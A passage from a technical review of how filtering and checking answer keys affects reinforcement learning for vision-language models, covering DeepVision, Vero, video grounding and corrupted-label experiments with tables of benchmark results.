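A higher minimum pass rate comes closer to a correctness check. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a project on text and code, keeps a programming problem only if a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, solves it in more than half of 16 attempts, to screen out problems with faulty tests. A four-option question answered by guessing would pass this filter less than 1% of the time. However, the filter also removes sound problems that the strong model usually fails.

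For the text-only mathematics problems in *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral sampled 16 solutions per problem and removed problems where most solutions agreed with each other but not with the key. This check needs no extra responses. If most rollouts on the geometry item answered 126 and the key was 54, the rule would remove the item. The rule misses a wrong key when most rollouts make the same mistake, as would happen here if most reported the smaller angle, 54.

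Developers can also make guessing harder. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions with numerical or symbolic answers as free-form ones. Questions that a model could solve without the image were also removed, and the final set had 80,000 visual reasoning problems. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) discards multiple-choice and true/false questions from its visual reasoning tasks. Based on the figures in the table, removing the options from a broken question could cut its chance of surviving from 90% to about 15%. Guo and colleagues object that this also discards well-made wrong options, which give the policy useful mistakes to learn from. Their objection concerns sound questions, however, and if a chart is blank, no set of wrong options can make the answer depend on it.

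### Vero's checks on questions and keys

Sarch and colleagues put more of their effort into choosing datasets. They started with over 250 candidates and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 examples, most of those with low-resolution images, and those with yes/no questions, which are easy to guess. They then inspected about 50 examples from each of the roughly 100 that remained, and kept 59 datasets.

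Inspecting 50 examples is enough to expose a very bad dataset but not to measure an error rate precisely. To meet the limit of under 5%, a sample of 50 can contain at most two errors. A dataset with 10% wrong items would pass about 11% of the time, and one with 4% would fail about a third of the time. The inspection also does not identify the bad items outside the sample.

The next step checks each item individually. A large Qwen model is given the image and question, but not the answer key, and flags the item if it fails any of the five criteria. One rejected item pairs a microscope image of chromosomes with a question about the subject's country of citizenship. Another has a key of 20.76% for a share that can't be read that precisely from its pie chart, which has no percentages on it. A third is about when "the place" in a cemetery scene was created, which is ambiguous because the scene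 contains gravestones, a round tower and a statue. Sarch and colleagues relaxed the rules for general-knowledge questions, which legitimately need facts from outside the image.

In Vero, a text-only model sorts each answer key as multiple choice, number, short text or unresolvable before rules standardise the keys. Vero discards the unresolvable keys, including "AC = 4, BD = 4", as well as phrases such as "Isosceles triangle". Many of these are probably correct answers that the reward program cannot score. The model does not see the image, so it can recognise a wrong key only if the key is impossible in itself. Sarch and colleagues give the example of a correlation of 1.215, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1.

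An answer key of 54 for the geometry item would therefore pass both of Vero's item-level checks but fail DeepVision's third stage, if Gemini solved the problem correctly. Vero, however, explicitly tests for questions that demand more precision than the picture allows, a problem that is not among DeepVision's five labels.

### How often the checker is wrong

The 22,000 items that DeepVision's last stage removed cannot all be assumed to be defective. Suppose that 15% of the 99,000 items were bad, and that Gemini flagged 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It would flag 22% of the collection, as it did in fact. About 2% of the remaining items would still be bad, and some 8,400 good items would be gone. But other assumptions produce the same 22%:

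| Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Bad share before the check | Bad share after | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 23% | 2.9% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 1.9% | 8,400 |
| 90% | 20% | 3% | 0.4% | 19,200 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 6,900 |

In the third row, nearly nine in ten of the discarded items are sound. In the last row, almost a fifth of the collection is still defective after the check. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine samples of both the accepted and rejected items.

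Audits of other image datasets have found a wide range of error rates. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark on fire and smoke, reports errors in 12.9% of 2,800 hand-checked multiple-choice items. Most were ambiguities, mismatches in meaning or inconsistent answer formats that its developers could correct. *DatBench* removed 17.2% of ChartQAPro, 5.9% of MathVerse, 4.2% of AI2D (a set of science diagrams) and 0.4% of LogicVista. Its percentages count only questions that every model had failed, so they leave out any defective question that some model "solved". A 15% share of bad items is plausible by these standards. But most of these sets are benchmarks, which developers tend to prepare more carefully than training data, and the pass-rate band may have raised DeepVision's share further.

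*What "Not" to Detect* (2025) gives direct evidence on false alarms. It used Gemini 2.5 to check 1,000 labels in a new dataset against the images, and Gemini flagged 78 as wrong. Human inspection found that the dataset was wrong in 23 of these cases and Gemini in 55. Gemini flagged fewer than 6% of the correct labels, but most of its flags were false because few labels were wrong. The resulting estimate of 2.3% wrong labels is a minimum, because people inspected only the flagged labels.

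*MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational systems that handle text, images and sound, includes an audit of accepted and rejected items. Three annotators found the reference answer correct in all 30 accepted items they examined and in 55.7% of the 70 rejected ones, so acceptances were far more trustworthy than rejections. People later restored 44 rejected items to the benchmark.

Detection rates can be low too. *Answer with Evidence* (2026), a paper on questions about roadside traffic scenes, planted errors in 200 items and gave them to two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The two models caught 50.0% and 47.4% of wrong counts, and about 83% of extra boxes drawn around objects. When the boxes came from a different scene, one model detected the error 26.7% of the time and the other 51.1%. These rates are closer to the last row of the table than to the second. They may not carry over to DeepVision, where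 a different model checked school mathematics, but they make it unsafe to assume a 90% detection rate.

Checkers and people sometimes disagree because the standard is unclear. In a test for *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024), three people and a model each sorted 60 items into good and bad. Agreement among the people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.55. It averaged 0.64 when the model replaced one person. The model was as consistent with the people as they were with one another, but the people agreed only moderately.

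Possible false alarms are a reason to discard items, as Sun and colleagues did, rather than repair them. In the 15% example, suppose that all the defects are wrong keys, and that Gemini's replacement is right whenever the original key was wrong. Using its answers would repair about 13,400 items, but it would also put wrong keys on the 8,400 good items where Gemini had made a mistake. Including the 1,500 bad items that Gemini missed, 10% of the 99,000 would then have wrong keys, compared with 2% after discarding. The new wrong keys would also be mistakes that a model makes, so they would be more likely to match the policy's own mistakes. *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a system that revises fine-tuning data in repeated rounds, can similarly adopt a rule that favours filtering if rewriting lowers the benchmark score.

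### Hard questions and shared mistakes

False alarms are not spread evenly across items, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their check may remove some good but hard items. In the 15% example, suppose Gemini wrongly flags 4% of good items in the easier half of the collection and 16% in the harder half. The average is still 10%, but about 6,700 of the 8,400 good items lost come from the harder half.

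Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MMFineReason* how strongly a teacher model's agreement with the answer key depends on problem difficulty. Their teacher, a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters, answered 2.29 million image problems, and they kept the 1.81 million where its answer matched the key. They measured difficulty by having a much smaller model try each problem four times.

| Dataset | Average pass rate of the small model | Teacher agrees with the key |
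|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90% | 96% |
| MMK12 (school problems) | 77% | 91% |
| Geometry3K | 44% | 54% |
| GameQA-140K (games) | 40% | 61% |
| Raven (pattern puzzles) | 24% | 39% |

MMK12 is the human-annotated set for MM-Eureka, an earlier open project on visual reasoning. The GameQA row is the most informative. Its developers generated the questions from the games' code, so a program worked out the answers. Some of the questions may be unclear, since Sarch and colleagues added explanations to a few of them, but most of the 48,000 disagreements are probably the teacher's mistakes. A strict agreement check would discard those items, so Sun and colleagues' exemption for game data seems sensible. The low agreement on Geometry3K is harder to interpret because the count doesn't distinguish between wrong keys, different answer formats and failures by the teacher.

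The order of the filters also affects which sound problems are kept. Lin and colleagues identified 123,000 problems that the small model failed all four times but where the teacher agreed with the answer key. They used these as a compact set for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written solutions instead of rewards. DeepVision's pipeline drops problems with no matching answers before the stronger model checks them, so it loses the sound ones among them. This order saves money because Gemini checks only 99,000 items instead of 880,000, and the policy would have learned nothing from the lost problems until it began to solve them. Filtering by difficulty can also hurt performance in other ways. In supervised fine-tuning for *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a difficulty filter lowered the average score from 55.2 to 51.3, which its developers attribute to reduced diversity.

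A checker can also accept a wrong key because it makes the same mistake. If the geometry question is easy to misread as asking for the smaller angle, both the policy and the checker may answer 54. The pass-rate band, applied before the checker, already favours keys that models tend to produce. In the earlier example, 300 wrong keys survived the band, and 180 of them were frequently matched. If those 180 are common model mistakes, and the checker repeats a fifth of them but only 1% of the other 120, which are accidental, it accepts 36 of the first group and about one of the second. The checker then catches 88% of the wrong keys, but nearly all of those it misses are the kind that pull the policy towards a wrong answer.

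Using models from different developers should reduce this overlap. Sun and colleagues used Xiaomi's MiMo-VL for rollouts and Gemini for the check. Leng and colleagues had a Qwen model attempt the problems, Gemini write the solutions and GPT-4o confirm that the final answers matched the keys. This precaution matters because they chose mathematics problems with pass rates of at most 20% for reinforcement learning, and a problem with a wrong key can also fall in that range if the model occasionally matches the key. In Lin and colleagues' work, the teacher, the models used to measure difficulty and the models to be trained were all Qwen3-VL models. Models from different companies can still share a misreading. Rechecking the rejected items would not reveal it, and neither would a higher rate of agreement, so people have to solve a sample of the accepted items independently.

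## Training runs with and without correctness checks

Developers can learn how often a check is right by inspecting a sample of items. To learn whether the check improves training, they have to train the same model with and without it and compare the test scores. Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind for questions about images. They ran it because Shao and colleagues' results with random rewards had cast doubt on the need for correct answer keys.

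### DeepVision with and without Gemini's check

Both runs lasted 200 steps and started from MiMo-VL-7B-SFT-2508, a model that already reasoned step by step before answering. The verified run used DeepVision-103K, which contains 26,000 visual puzzles and 77,000 mathematics items that passed Gemini's check. The unverified run added the 22,000 mathematics items that Gemini had rejected, for a total of 125,000. Every item in both runs had already passed the difficulty filter.

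Both runs used GSPO, the GRPO variant that Vero also builds on. GSPO calculates advantages as GRPO does, so a wrong answer key affects them in the same way. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other response earned 0, with no reward for formatting.

The table gives the results in per cent. M³CoT, the only benchmark not described earlier, tests multi-step reasoning across a range of subjects. The last column shows the gain without the check divided by the gain with it.

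| Benchmark | Questions | Before training | Unverified | Verified | Cost of skipping the check | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 1,740 | 74.42 | 82.36 | 82.98 | 0.62 | 93% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 50.69 | 53.02 | 55.23 | 2.21 | 51% |
| MathVerse | 788 | 72.71 | 73.47 | 76.26 | 2.79 | 21% |
| LogicVista | 448 | 60.71 | 62.86 | 65.92 | 3.06 | 41% |
| Mathematics average | | 64.63 | 67.93 | 70.10 | 2.17 | 60% |
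| MMMU | 900 | 63.77 | 69.33 | 71.00 | 1.67 | 77% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 60.69 | 67.80 | 69.19 | 1.39 | 84% |
| M³CoT | 2,318 | 70.02 | 71.70 | 72.56 | 0.86 | 66% |
| General average | | 64.83 | 69.61 | 70.92 | 1.31 | 78% |

The unverified run improved on all seven benchmarks, with 60% of the verified run's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on the general benchmarks. Most of the unverified run's mathematics gain came from WeMath, where the two runs scored nearly the same. On the other three mathematics benchmarks together, the unverified run had 39% of the verified run's gain. The largest gap between the runs was on LogicVista, which is the smallest test. Sun and colleagues also report a LogicVista score of 65.62 for the verified model, which differs from the score in this comparison by about one question.

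### Chance and the mix of data

Each condition had only one training run, and a second pair with different random seeds might have produced a larger or smaller gap. The compute required is a likely reason the runs were not repeated, since each occupied 32 GPUs for about 100 hours at half an hour per step.

The limited number of test questions also adds uncertainty. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a standard error for the difference of about 3.2 points on LogicVista, 1.1 on the mathematics average and 1.0 on the general average. The mathematics gap is then about twice its standard error, and the general gap about 1.3 times. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but they still leave out the variation between training runs. The verified run scored higher on all seven benchmarks, but this adds little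 evidence because a lucky run could raise all seven scores at once.

Two further runs give a rough idea of how much scores fluctuate. Sun and colleagues trained on the verified mathematics items alone, once for 150 steps and once for 200. They write that the extra steps improved every benchmark, but in their results MMMU fell from 70.00 to 68.50 and LogicVista from 63.98 to 63.53. The extra 50 steps on verified data changed the MMMU score by almost as much as the correctness check did. The averages were steadier, rising by 0.34 points in mathematics and 0.06 on the general benchmarks, so they are better evidence than any single row of the table.

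Puzzles also made up a larger share of the verified set (about 25%) than of the unverified one (21%), which could explain some of the gap in mathematics because training on puzzles improves mathematics scores too. But after 200 steps, a run on the verified mathematics items alone scored 69.02 in mathematics and 70.27 on the general benchmarks, both higher than the unverified mix. Interpolating between no puzzles and 25% suggests that the smaller share lowered the unverified run's mathematics score by about 0.2 points, a tenth of the gap between the two main runs.

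Another possibility is that the rejected items were harmless but took the place of useful ones. They made up 18% of the unverified set, so the other items filled the equivalent of about 165 steps instead of 200. In the mathematics-only runs, training for 50 fewer steps lowered the score by 0.34 points, so losing 35 steps' worth of sound data should lower it by about a quarter of a point. That would explain only a small part of the 2.17-point gap, so unless the rest is due to chance, the rejected items themselves did harm.

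The training set-up makes a wrong answer key more likely to harm the model than to waste computation. In each step, the program draws 512 items, samples 16 rollouts for each, discards groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, and updates the model on 256 of the remaining items. If no rollout matches an item's wrong key, the item uses some computation but is left out of the update. The rejected items that reached the update had some rollouts that matched the key and some that did not, which is when a wrong key does harm.

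Both runs included the puzzles, which also makes the unverified mathematics items look better than they were. A 50-step run on the puzzles alone scored 67.12 in mathematics and 69.09 on the general benchmarks. The verified run, which added 150 steps' worth of mathematics, scored 2.98 and 1.83 points higher than the puzzles-only run. The unverified run, which added about 158 steps' worth, scored only 0.81 and 0.52 points higher. By this measure, the unverified mathematics items contributed little more than a quarter of what the verified ones did. This estimate is rough because the benefits of the puzzles and the mathematics overlap. Verified mathematics alone reached 68.68 after 150 steps, so the two kinds of data together gained less than the sum of their separate gains.

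### Whether the check was necessary

Sun and colleagues conclude that the check is "necessary". The unverified run improved on every benchmark, so the check was clearly not necessary for improvement, though it may have been necessary for the full improvement within 200 steps. The experiment can't show whether a longer run on unverified data would catch up, but the delay would have to be substantial, because the verified mathematics items scored higher on both averages after 150 steps than the unverified mix did after 200.

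Clean answer keys also did not guarantee better results. Sun and colleagues trained the same model, under the same settings, on the human-annotated items of MM-Eureka and on the human-curated MathBook. The four mathematics scores average 65.90 for MM-Eureka and 66.09 for MathBook, both about two points below the unverified DeepVision mix. The datasets also differ in topics, difficulty and whether they include visual puzzles, among other things, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much wrong keys lower scores. It does show that other properties of a dataset can matter as much as checking its answers.

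The amount of data did not limit either run. The 200 steps used about 51,000 items for updates. Including the groups that the program discarded, each run drew at least 102,000 items, which is about one pass through the verified set and four fifths of the unverified one. Extra items become useful when a smaller set would otherwise start to repeat, and neither run had repeated much of its data, if any. The larger set's size therefore could not make up for its errors. In these conditions, discarding 22,000 items does little harm, even if many of them are sound.

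Other developers have discarded far more. *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to find buttons and other elements on screenshots, describes cutting about 300,000 automatically generated items to 3,018 before GRPO training. Many of the original items had bounding boxes in the wrong place or off the screen.

The DeepVision experiment also doesn't show which defects harmed training, because Sun and colleagues removed unreadable images, incomplete questions, mismatches and wrong keys together. If most of the harm came from blank images, a test for those that takes little compute would be nearly as good as having Gemini solve every problem, whereas if it came from wrong keys, Gemini's solutions would be the part of the check that matters. Separate runs that each restored one group of rejected items could settle this,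 preferably after people had checked how many items in each group were really defective.

### Vero's filters

Sarch and colleagues tested their two item-level filters separately by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The question filter screens questions against the image, and the answer filter standardises answer keys and discards those that the reward program can't score. The table gives the average score in each category. A dash means they did not apply the answer filter because the keys already had a standard form.

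| Category | Neither filter | Question filter | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 45.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Spatial reasoning and actions | 56.3 | 58.2 | – |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Grounding, counting and search | 54.7 | 54.1 | – |

The question filter raised the spatial score by 1.9 points but lowered grounding by 0.6 and STEM by 1.8. The average change across the five categories is almost zero. Sarch and colleagues describe the effects as mixed but do not discuss the STEM drop. They kept both filters for every category where they could apply them, arguing that the largest gains outweighed the small losses. The STEM loss doesn't fit that description well, since it is about as large as the spatial gain.

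The STEM loss may come from the filter's rule against outside knowledge. Except in the knowledge category, the filter rejects a question if the solver needs information that is not visible in the image. Vero's STEM data includes textbook science and medical images, where sound questions often require such information. The filter may therefore have removed some of the most useful questions, though no experiment tested this. The loss could also be due to chance, since Sarch and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison.

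The answer filter made a difference only in the knowledge category, where it added 2.1 points. Several datasets in that category have more than one annotator per question, and the verifier accepts any of their answers. When annotators disagree, the accepted answers can be unrelated, such as "fish", "float" and "tow" for the same question. A policy can then earn the reward with any of several answers, most of them wrong. In the chart and STEM data, the key is more often a single number or letter, so the filter has less to correct. The size of the gain is hard to compare with Vero's other results. The finished model averages only 52.8 in the knowledge category, below all three scores in the table, so the two sets of results apparently come from different tests or scoring.

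The "unfiltered" items came from datasets that had already passed a manual screen for an error rate below 5%, so the small effects are not evidence that training tolerates bad items. By the pooled formula given earlier, $J$ is at least 0.90 when 5% of keys are wrong. If all of Gemini's rejections in DeepVision were wrong keys, $J$ for the unverified mix would be between 0.65 and 0.82. A second filter on a fairly clean collection should therefore have less effect than a first correctness check on a dirtier one. Vero's item filters also do not test whether a plausible key is right, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of removing plausible but wrong keys.

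In another experiment, Sarch and colleagues kept the items the same and changed the verifier. One run used Math-Verify for every item, and the other used a separate scoring rule for each type of answer, such as giving credit for a box that sufficiently overlaps the stored one. After one pass through all 600,000 items, the run with specialised rules scored only 0.5 points higher on charts, 0.6 on STEM and 0.9 on spatial tasks, but 3.4 higher on knowledge and 4.0 on grounding. In captioning and instruction following, training with Math-Verify reduced the score from 64.8 to 34.3, while training with the specialised rules raised it to 70.6.

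The differences on knowledge, grounding and captioning are larger than any effect of the item filters, and they vary with answer format. Math-Verify was built for mathematical answers and is unreliable for grading captions or bounding boxes that are a few pixels off. For a collection with varied answer types, fixing the verifier may improve results more than removing questions, and it keeps all the data.

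### Choosing datasets instead of items

Sarch and colleagues found larger effects when they compared ways of choosing whole datasets. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for one pass on 100,000 items from a single category. The average STEM score rose by 4.6 points with the STEM datasets they selected and by 2.9 with the STEM part of FineVision, a large public collection. It fell by 0.2 with a random sample of the candidates. On charts and text in images, the gains were 3.4 points with the selected datasets, 1.9 with FineVision and 2.5 with the random sample.

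The gap between selected and random STEM data is nearly five points, more than twice DeepVision's mathematics gap, but correctness is only one of several differences between the two datasets. Selection also depended on image resolution, question type and answer format, and the selected items may have been closer to what the benchmarks test. On charts, random sampling beat FineVision, which suggests that a dataset's reputation is a poor guide to its value for reinforcement learning.

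Relevance plays an explicit part in the selection method that Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-G1*, describe. They combined 46 datasets covering charts, mathematics, medicine and other subjects, and used an influence function to decide what to keep. An influence function estimates how much training on one item would help or hurt the model on another. Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model for each item, so they used an approximation:

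1. A reference model, fine-tuned on part of the data, writes a solution to the item.
2. The program computes the gradient for that solution, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the solution more likely.
3. It compares this direction with the gradients of other training items and of items from the target tasks, using cosine similarity.
4. Items with low average similarity drop out, while the developers keep the different subjects in balance.

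This left 40,000 items. Before each of two rounds of GRPO, Zha and colleagues also removed items that the current model answered correctly less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.

Scores were lower on all seven benchmarks without this selection. They were 71.5 rather than 76.1 on MathVista (a test of mathematical reasoning about images), 25.3 rather than 31.3 on MathVision, and 44.0 rather than 50.2 on LogicVista. The model had scored 25.1 on MathVision before training, so training on the unselected mix brought almost no improvement there. It lowered the ChartQAPro score from 46.7 to 42.9, while training with selection raised it to 47.7. The average over the seven benchmarks was 50.9 before training, 53.9 after training without selection and 57.8 after training with it. Training without selection produced about 42% of the gain achieved with selection, a smaller share than DeepVision's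 unverified data produced.

It is impossible to say how much of this comes from removing defective items, because the run without selection dropped both the influence filter and the difficulty band, and may also have lost the balance between subjects. The influence filter is also not a correctness check. As Zha and colleagues describe it, the gradient comes from the model's own solution, so replacing a correct answer key with a wrong one would not directly change the item's score. A defective item might still score low if the model's solution to it looks unlike its solutions to other problems, but an ordinary geometry problem with a wrong key would look useful.

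### A controlled comparison with video

The comparison that best isolates one defect comes from video temporal grounding, in which the model receives a video and a description of an event and must give the event's start and end times. The reward is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and stored intervals divided by the total time the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the intervals do not overlap.

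Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoTG-R1*, looked for items with incomplete annotations. In one example, water hits rocks at both the beginning and the end of a video, but the annotated interval covers only the beginning, so a rollout that correctly points to the end gets no overlap reward. To find such items, they cut the annotated interval out of the video and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B how many seconds of the event remained. They discarded every item with an answer above zero.

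They then trained on 21,000 of the surviving items (10% of the full collection) and compared the result with training on a random 10% of the collection and on all of it. The policy was also Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the average IoU, multiplied by 100, on two test sets after GRPO and after supervised fine-tuning.

| Training data | GRPO, Charades-STA | GRPO, ActivityNet | Supervised, Charades-STA | Supervised, ActivityNet |
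|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 55.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 26.4 |
| Random 10% | 53.8 | 37.4 | 31.2 | 25.0 |
| Filtered 10% | 55.3 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 30.2 |

Filtering added 1.5 and 2.4 points under GRPO when the amount of data was held constant. The filtered tenth of the data also matched the full collection on Charades-STA and beat it on ActivityNet, using about an eighth of the compute, including the compute for filtering. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues trained on Charades-STA and tested on ActivityNet. Training on a filtered half of the data worked as well as training on all of it unfiltered.

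In a further set of runs, Dong and colleagues relaxed the filter in stages, allowing unannotated time of up to a tenth of the stored interval's length, then up to the same length, then up to ten times that length. The ActivityNet score fell from 40.6 to 39.9, 39.1 and 38.2, and the Charades-STA score from 55.9 to 55.4, 55.1 and 54.7. These runs also hid parts of the harder videos early in training, which is why the scores start higher than in the table. Chance could explain one gap of this size, but it is less likely to explain a steady decline on both tests.

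Leaving these items in nevertheless does only modest harm, given how common they are. By the filter's estimate, at least 39% of the items in each of the eight source datasets had an incomplete annotation. The harm may be modest because an incomplete interval mostly causes false negatives. A correct rollout can go unrewarded, but a rollout that matches the stored interval is still correct. In the theory, errors of this kind mainly delay learning. A wrong answer key in a mathematics problem also rewards a wrong answer, so such errors could do more harm even if they were much rarer.

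Supervised training was more sensitive to filtering, which added 8.2 points on Charades-STA and 5.2 on ActivityNet. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GRPO's narrow range of rewards. Another likely reason is that supervised training pushes the model towards every stored interval, including ones it would never have proposed, whereas GRPO can only strengthen intervals that the policy produces.

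Large gains from filtering in other kinds of training are therefore weak evidence about filtering for RLVR. In supervised training on video, *TimeLens2* (2026) reports an average IoU of 42.0 with about a million raw model-generated labels, and 45.8 after a pipeline removed inconsistent labels and refined the rest, leaving an eighth as many. *HyperEyes* (2026), a project on models that search for information using images and text, reports a gain of 7.2 points from discarding three quarters of 121,000 recorded search sessions. Its filter judged whole sequences of actions rather than questions and answer keys.

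The video results depend on flawed benchmarks. For *TimeLens* (2025), annotators re-examined three popular benchmarks, including Charades-STA and the ActivityNet set. In Charades-STA, 34.9% of the items had inaccurate intervals and 20.6% repeated another description of the same video. Several open models that had scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the old labels fell well behind it on the corrected ones. Dong and colleagues tested all their runs on the same flawed benchmarks, so the errors don't explain why the filtered data did better, but they make the size of the advantage uncertain.

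*TimeLens* also reports that training data contained even more errors than the benchmarks, and that re-annotating the videos with a model substantially improved results. It presents this gain as one in a series of cumulative improvements to the model. Because the new annotations replaced the questions as well as the intervals, the result does not show what filtering alone would have achieved.

Dong and colleagues also tried a filter that comes closest to an ordinary correctness check. The model judged whether the stored interval fitted the description, without searching the rest of the video for missed events. Training on the items that passed gave 53.1 on Charades-STA and 36.8 on ActivityNet, slightly worse than training on a random sample of the same size. Dong and colleagues explain that people had already chosen most of these intervals with care, so the model was often wrong when it rejected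 one. Nobody had systematically searched the rest of the video, where the same 7-billion-parameter model found real errors despite being no stronger than the policy it was helping to train.

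## Experiments with corrupted labels and ambiguous items in visual tasks

When developers compare filtered with unfiltered data, they rarely know how many of the discarded items were defective. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing errors themselves, because they then control the number and kind of errors. In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted between 0% and 100% of the labels in several visual tasks. They mainly wanted to test a training schedule that first encourages varied responses and later discourages them, but they also trained with ordinary GRPO as a baseline, which shows how much a given share of wrong labels reduces performance.

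### Moved boxes on screenshots

Most of the runs use GUI grounding, in which the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "close the window" and must output the point to click. The label is a box around the correct element, and the model is rewarded for clicking inside it. Xu and colleagues drew 500 training items and 500 test items from ScreenSpot. To corrupt an item, they moved its box to a random place on the screenshot, keeping its size and avoiding any overlap with the original. The model was then rewarded for clicking an arbitrary patch of the screen instead of the correct element.

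Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 70.6% of the test items correctly. After 1,000 steps on clean labels, it answered 82.2% correctly. It reached 81.8% with 20% of the boxes moved, 79.8% with 40%, 76.2% with 50%, and 72.0% with 80%. When every box was wrong, it finished at 71.0%, about where it started.

Xu and colleagues also tested three other models at the main noise levels. The last two columns of the table give the share of the gain from training on clean data that remained.

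| Model | Before training | Clean | 20% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise | Gain kept at 20% | Gain kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 88% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 61.2 | 37.4 | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 97% | 48% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 80% | 45% |

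The losses vary more in points than in percentages. Moving 20% of the boxes lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 0.4 points and Qwen2-VL-2B's by 5.2. Moving half of them lowered the scores by 6.0 and 22.4 points, respectively. Qwen2-VL-2B lost more because it was the weaker model and had far more to learn from the data.

These results fit the earlier calculation for a wrong key that the policy almost never matches. If a click has a 1% chance of landing in the moved box, about 92% of groups of eight contain no match and produce no update. With $q$ close to 0, the pooled $J$ is 0.8 at 20% noise, 0.5 at 50% and 0 at 100%, and the share of the gain that survived at each noise level is close to these values. The theory does not imply that gains will be proportional to $J$, but a roughly proportional pattern is likely if the corrupted items mostly produce no updates and the run stops after a fixed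 number of steps.

Xu and colleagues offer a narrower version of this explanation, limited to items where all eight rollouts already hit the right element. They call the resulting lack of an update self-gating and suggest that it accounts for part of the tolerance to label noise. It can hardly be the main reason for Qwen2-VL-2B, which kept 88% of its gain at 20% noise. That model was right on only 11.2% of test items before training, so it would rarely have hit the target eight times out of eight. A group of eight different wrong clicks also produces no update.

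To test whether the tolerance depended on how they prepared the images, Xu and colleagues retrained three models on fully corrupted labels with a different coordinate format and with resized screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 69.8 and 70.6 in these runs, again close to its starting point. They conclude that the tolerance is a property of GRPO itself. The reruns do not fully support this conclusion, because they varied the input but kept the same kind of noise. If they had moved each box onto a plausible but wrong element, such as a second "Submit" button on the same page, some rollouts would have hit it and GRPO would have reinforced them.

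The runs also don't show whether the corrupted items did any harm beyond replacing good ones. At 50% noise, the model had 250 uncorrupted items to learn from instead of 500, and that loss alone could explain the entire 6-point drop. A run on only those 250 items would show how much of the drop, if any, came from the corrupted items.

### Adding bad items to good ones

Another set of runs is closer to the choice a developer faces, because it keeps all 500 clean items and adds corrupted ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 79.4 with 50 corrupted items added, 80.8 with 100, 78.0 with 150, 77.6 with 200 and 78.0 with 250. All five scores are below the 82.2 it reached on the clean set alone, although Xu and colleagues describe 100 added items as the peak for ordinary GRPO. The five mixtures average 78.8, a gain 70% as large as the one from the clean set alone.

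This penalty seems heavier than in the first experiment, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The model scored 81.8 with 400 clean and 100 corrupted items, but 80.8 with 500 clean and 100 corrupted. With 200 corrupted items, it scored 79.8 alongside 300 clean ones and 77.6 alongside 500. The extra clean items are unlikely to have made the model worse. Chance is a simpler explanation, and it means that gaps of one or two points in these results carry little information.

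The small test also makes the scores imprecise. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 82%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.7 points. Scores also vary between training runs. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, trained a model of the same size three times with each of two rewards, changing only the random seed, and scores on the revised ScreenSpot moved by up to 1.3 points with one reward and 2.6 with the other. An error of two points in one score would change the share of the gain kept by 17 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained only 11.6 points with clean labels, but by less than 5 for Qwen2-VL-2B. The 97% in the table is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of a quarter of the gain. The decline at 50% noise is much more certain, since all four models show it and the smallest drop is 6 points.

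### Pet breeds and other tasks

For fine-grained classification, Xu and colleagues used photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, with four training images per breed, and replaced correct labels with other breeds chosen at random. They also ran experiments on object detection, on the newer screenshot set MMBench-GUI L2, and on the text-only word problems of GSM8K. The detection scores are mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the true ones.

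| Task and model | Before training | Clean | 50% noise | 100% noise | Gain kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.2 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 81% |
| MMBench-GUI L2, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.0 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 86% |
| Object detection, Qwen2-VL-2B | 9.56 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 10.79 | 99% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 77.2 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 33% |

On pets, accuracy was 68.8 with either 20% or 40% of the labels wrong, and the model still improved, to 64.7, with 80% wrong. The wrong labels were spread across 36 other breeds, so even at 80% noise the true breed was, on average, the most common label for its photographs. The model also made 24 passes over the pet data, compared with four over the screenshots, which gave it more opportunity to learn from a weak signal.

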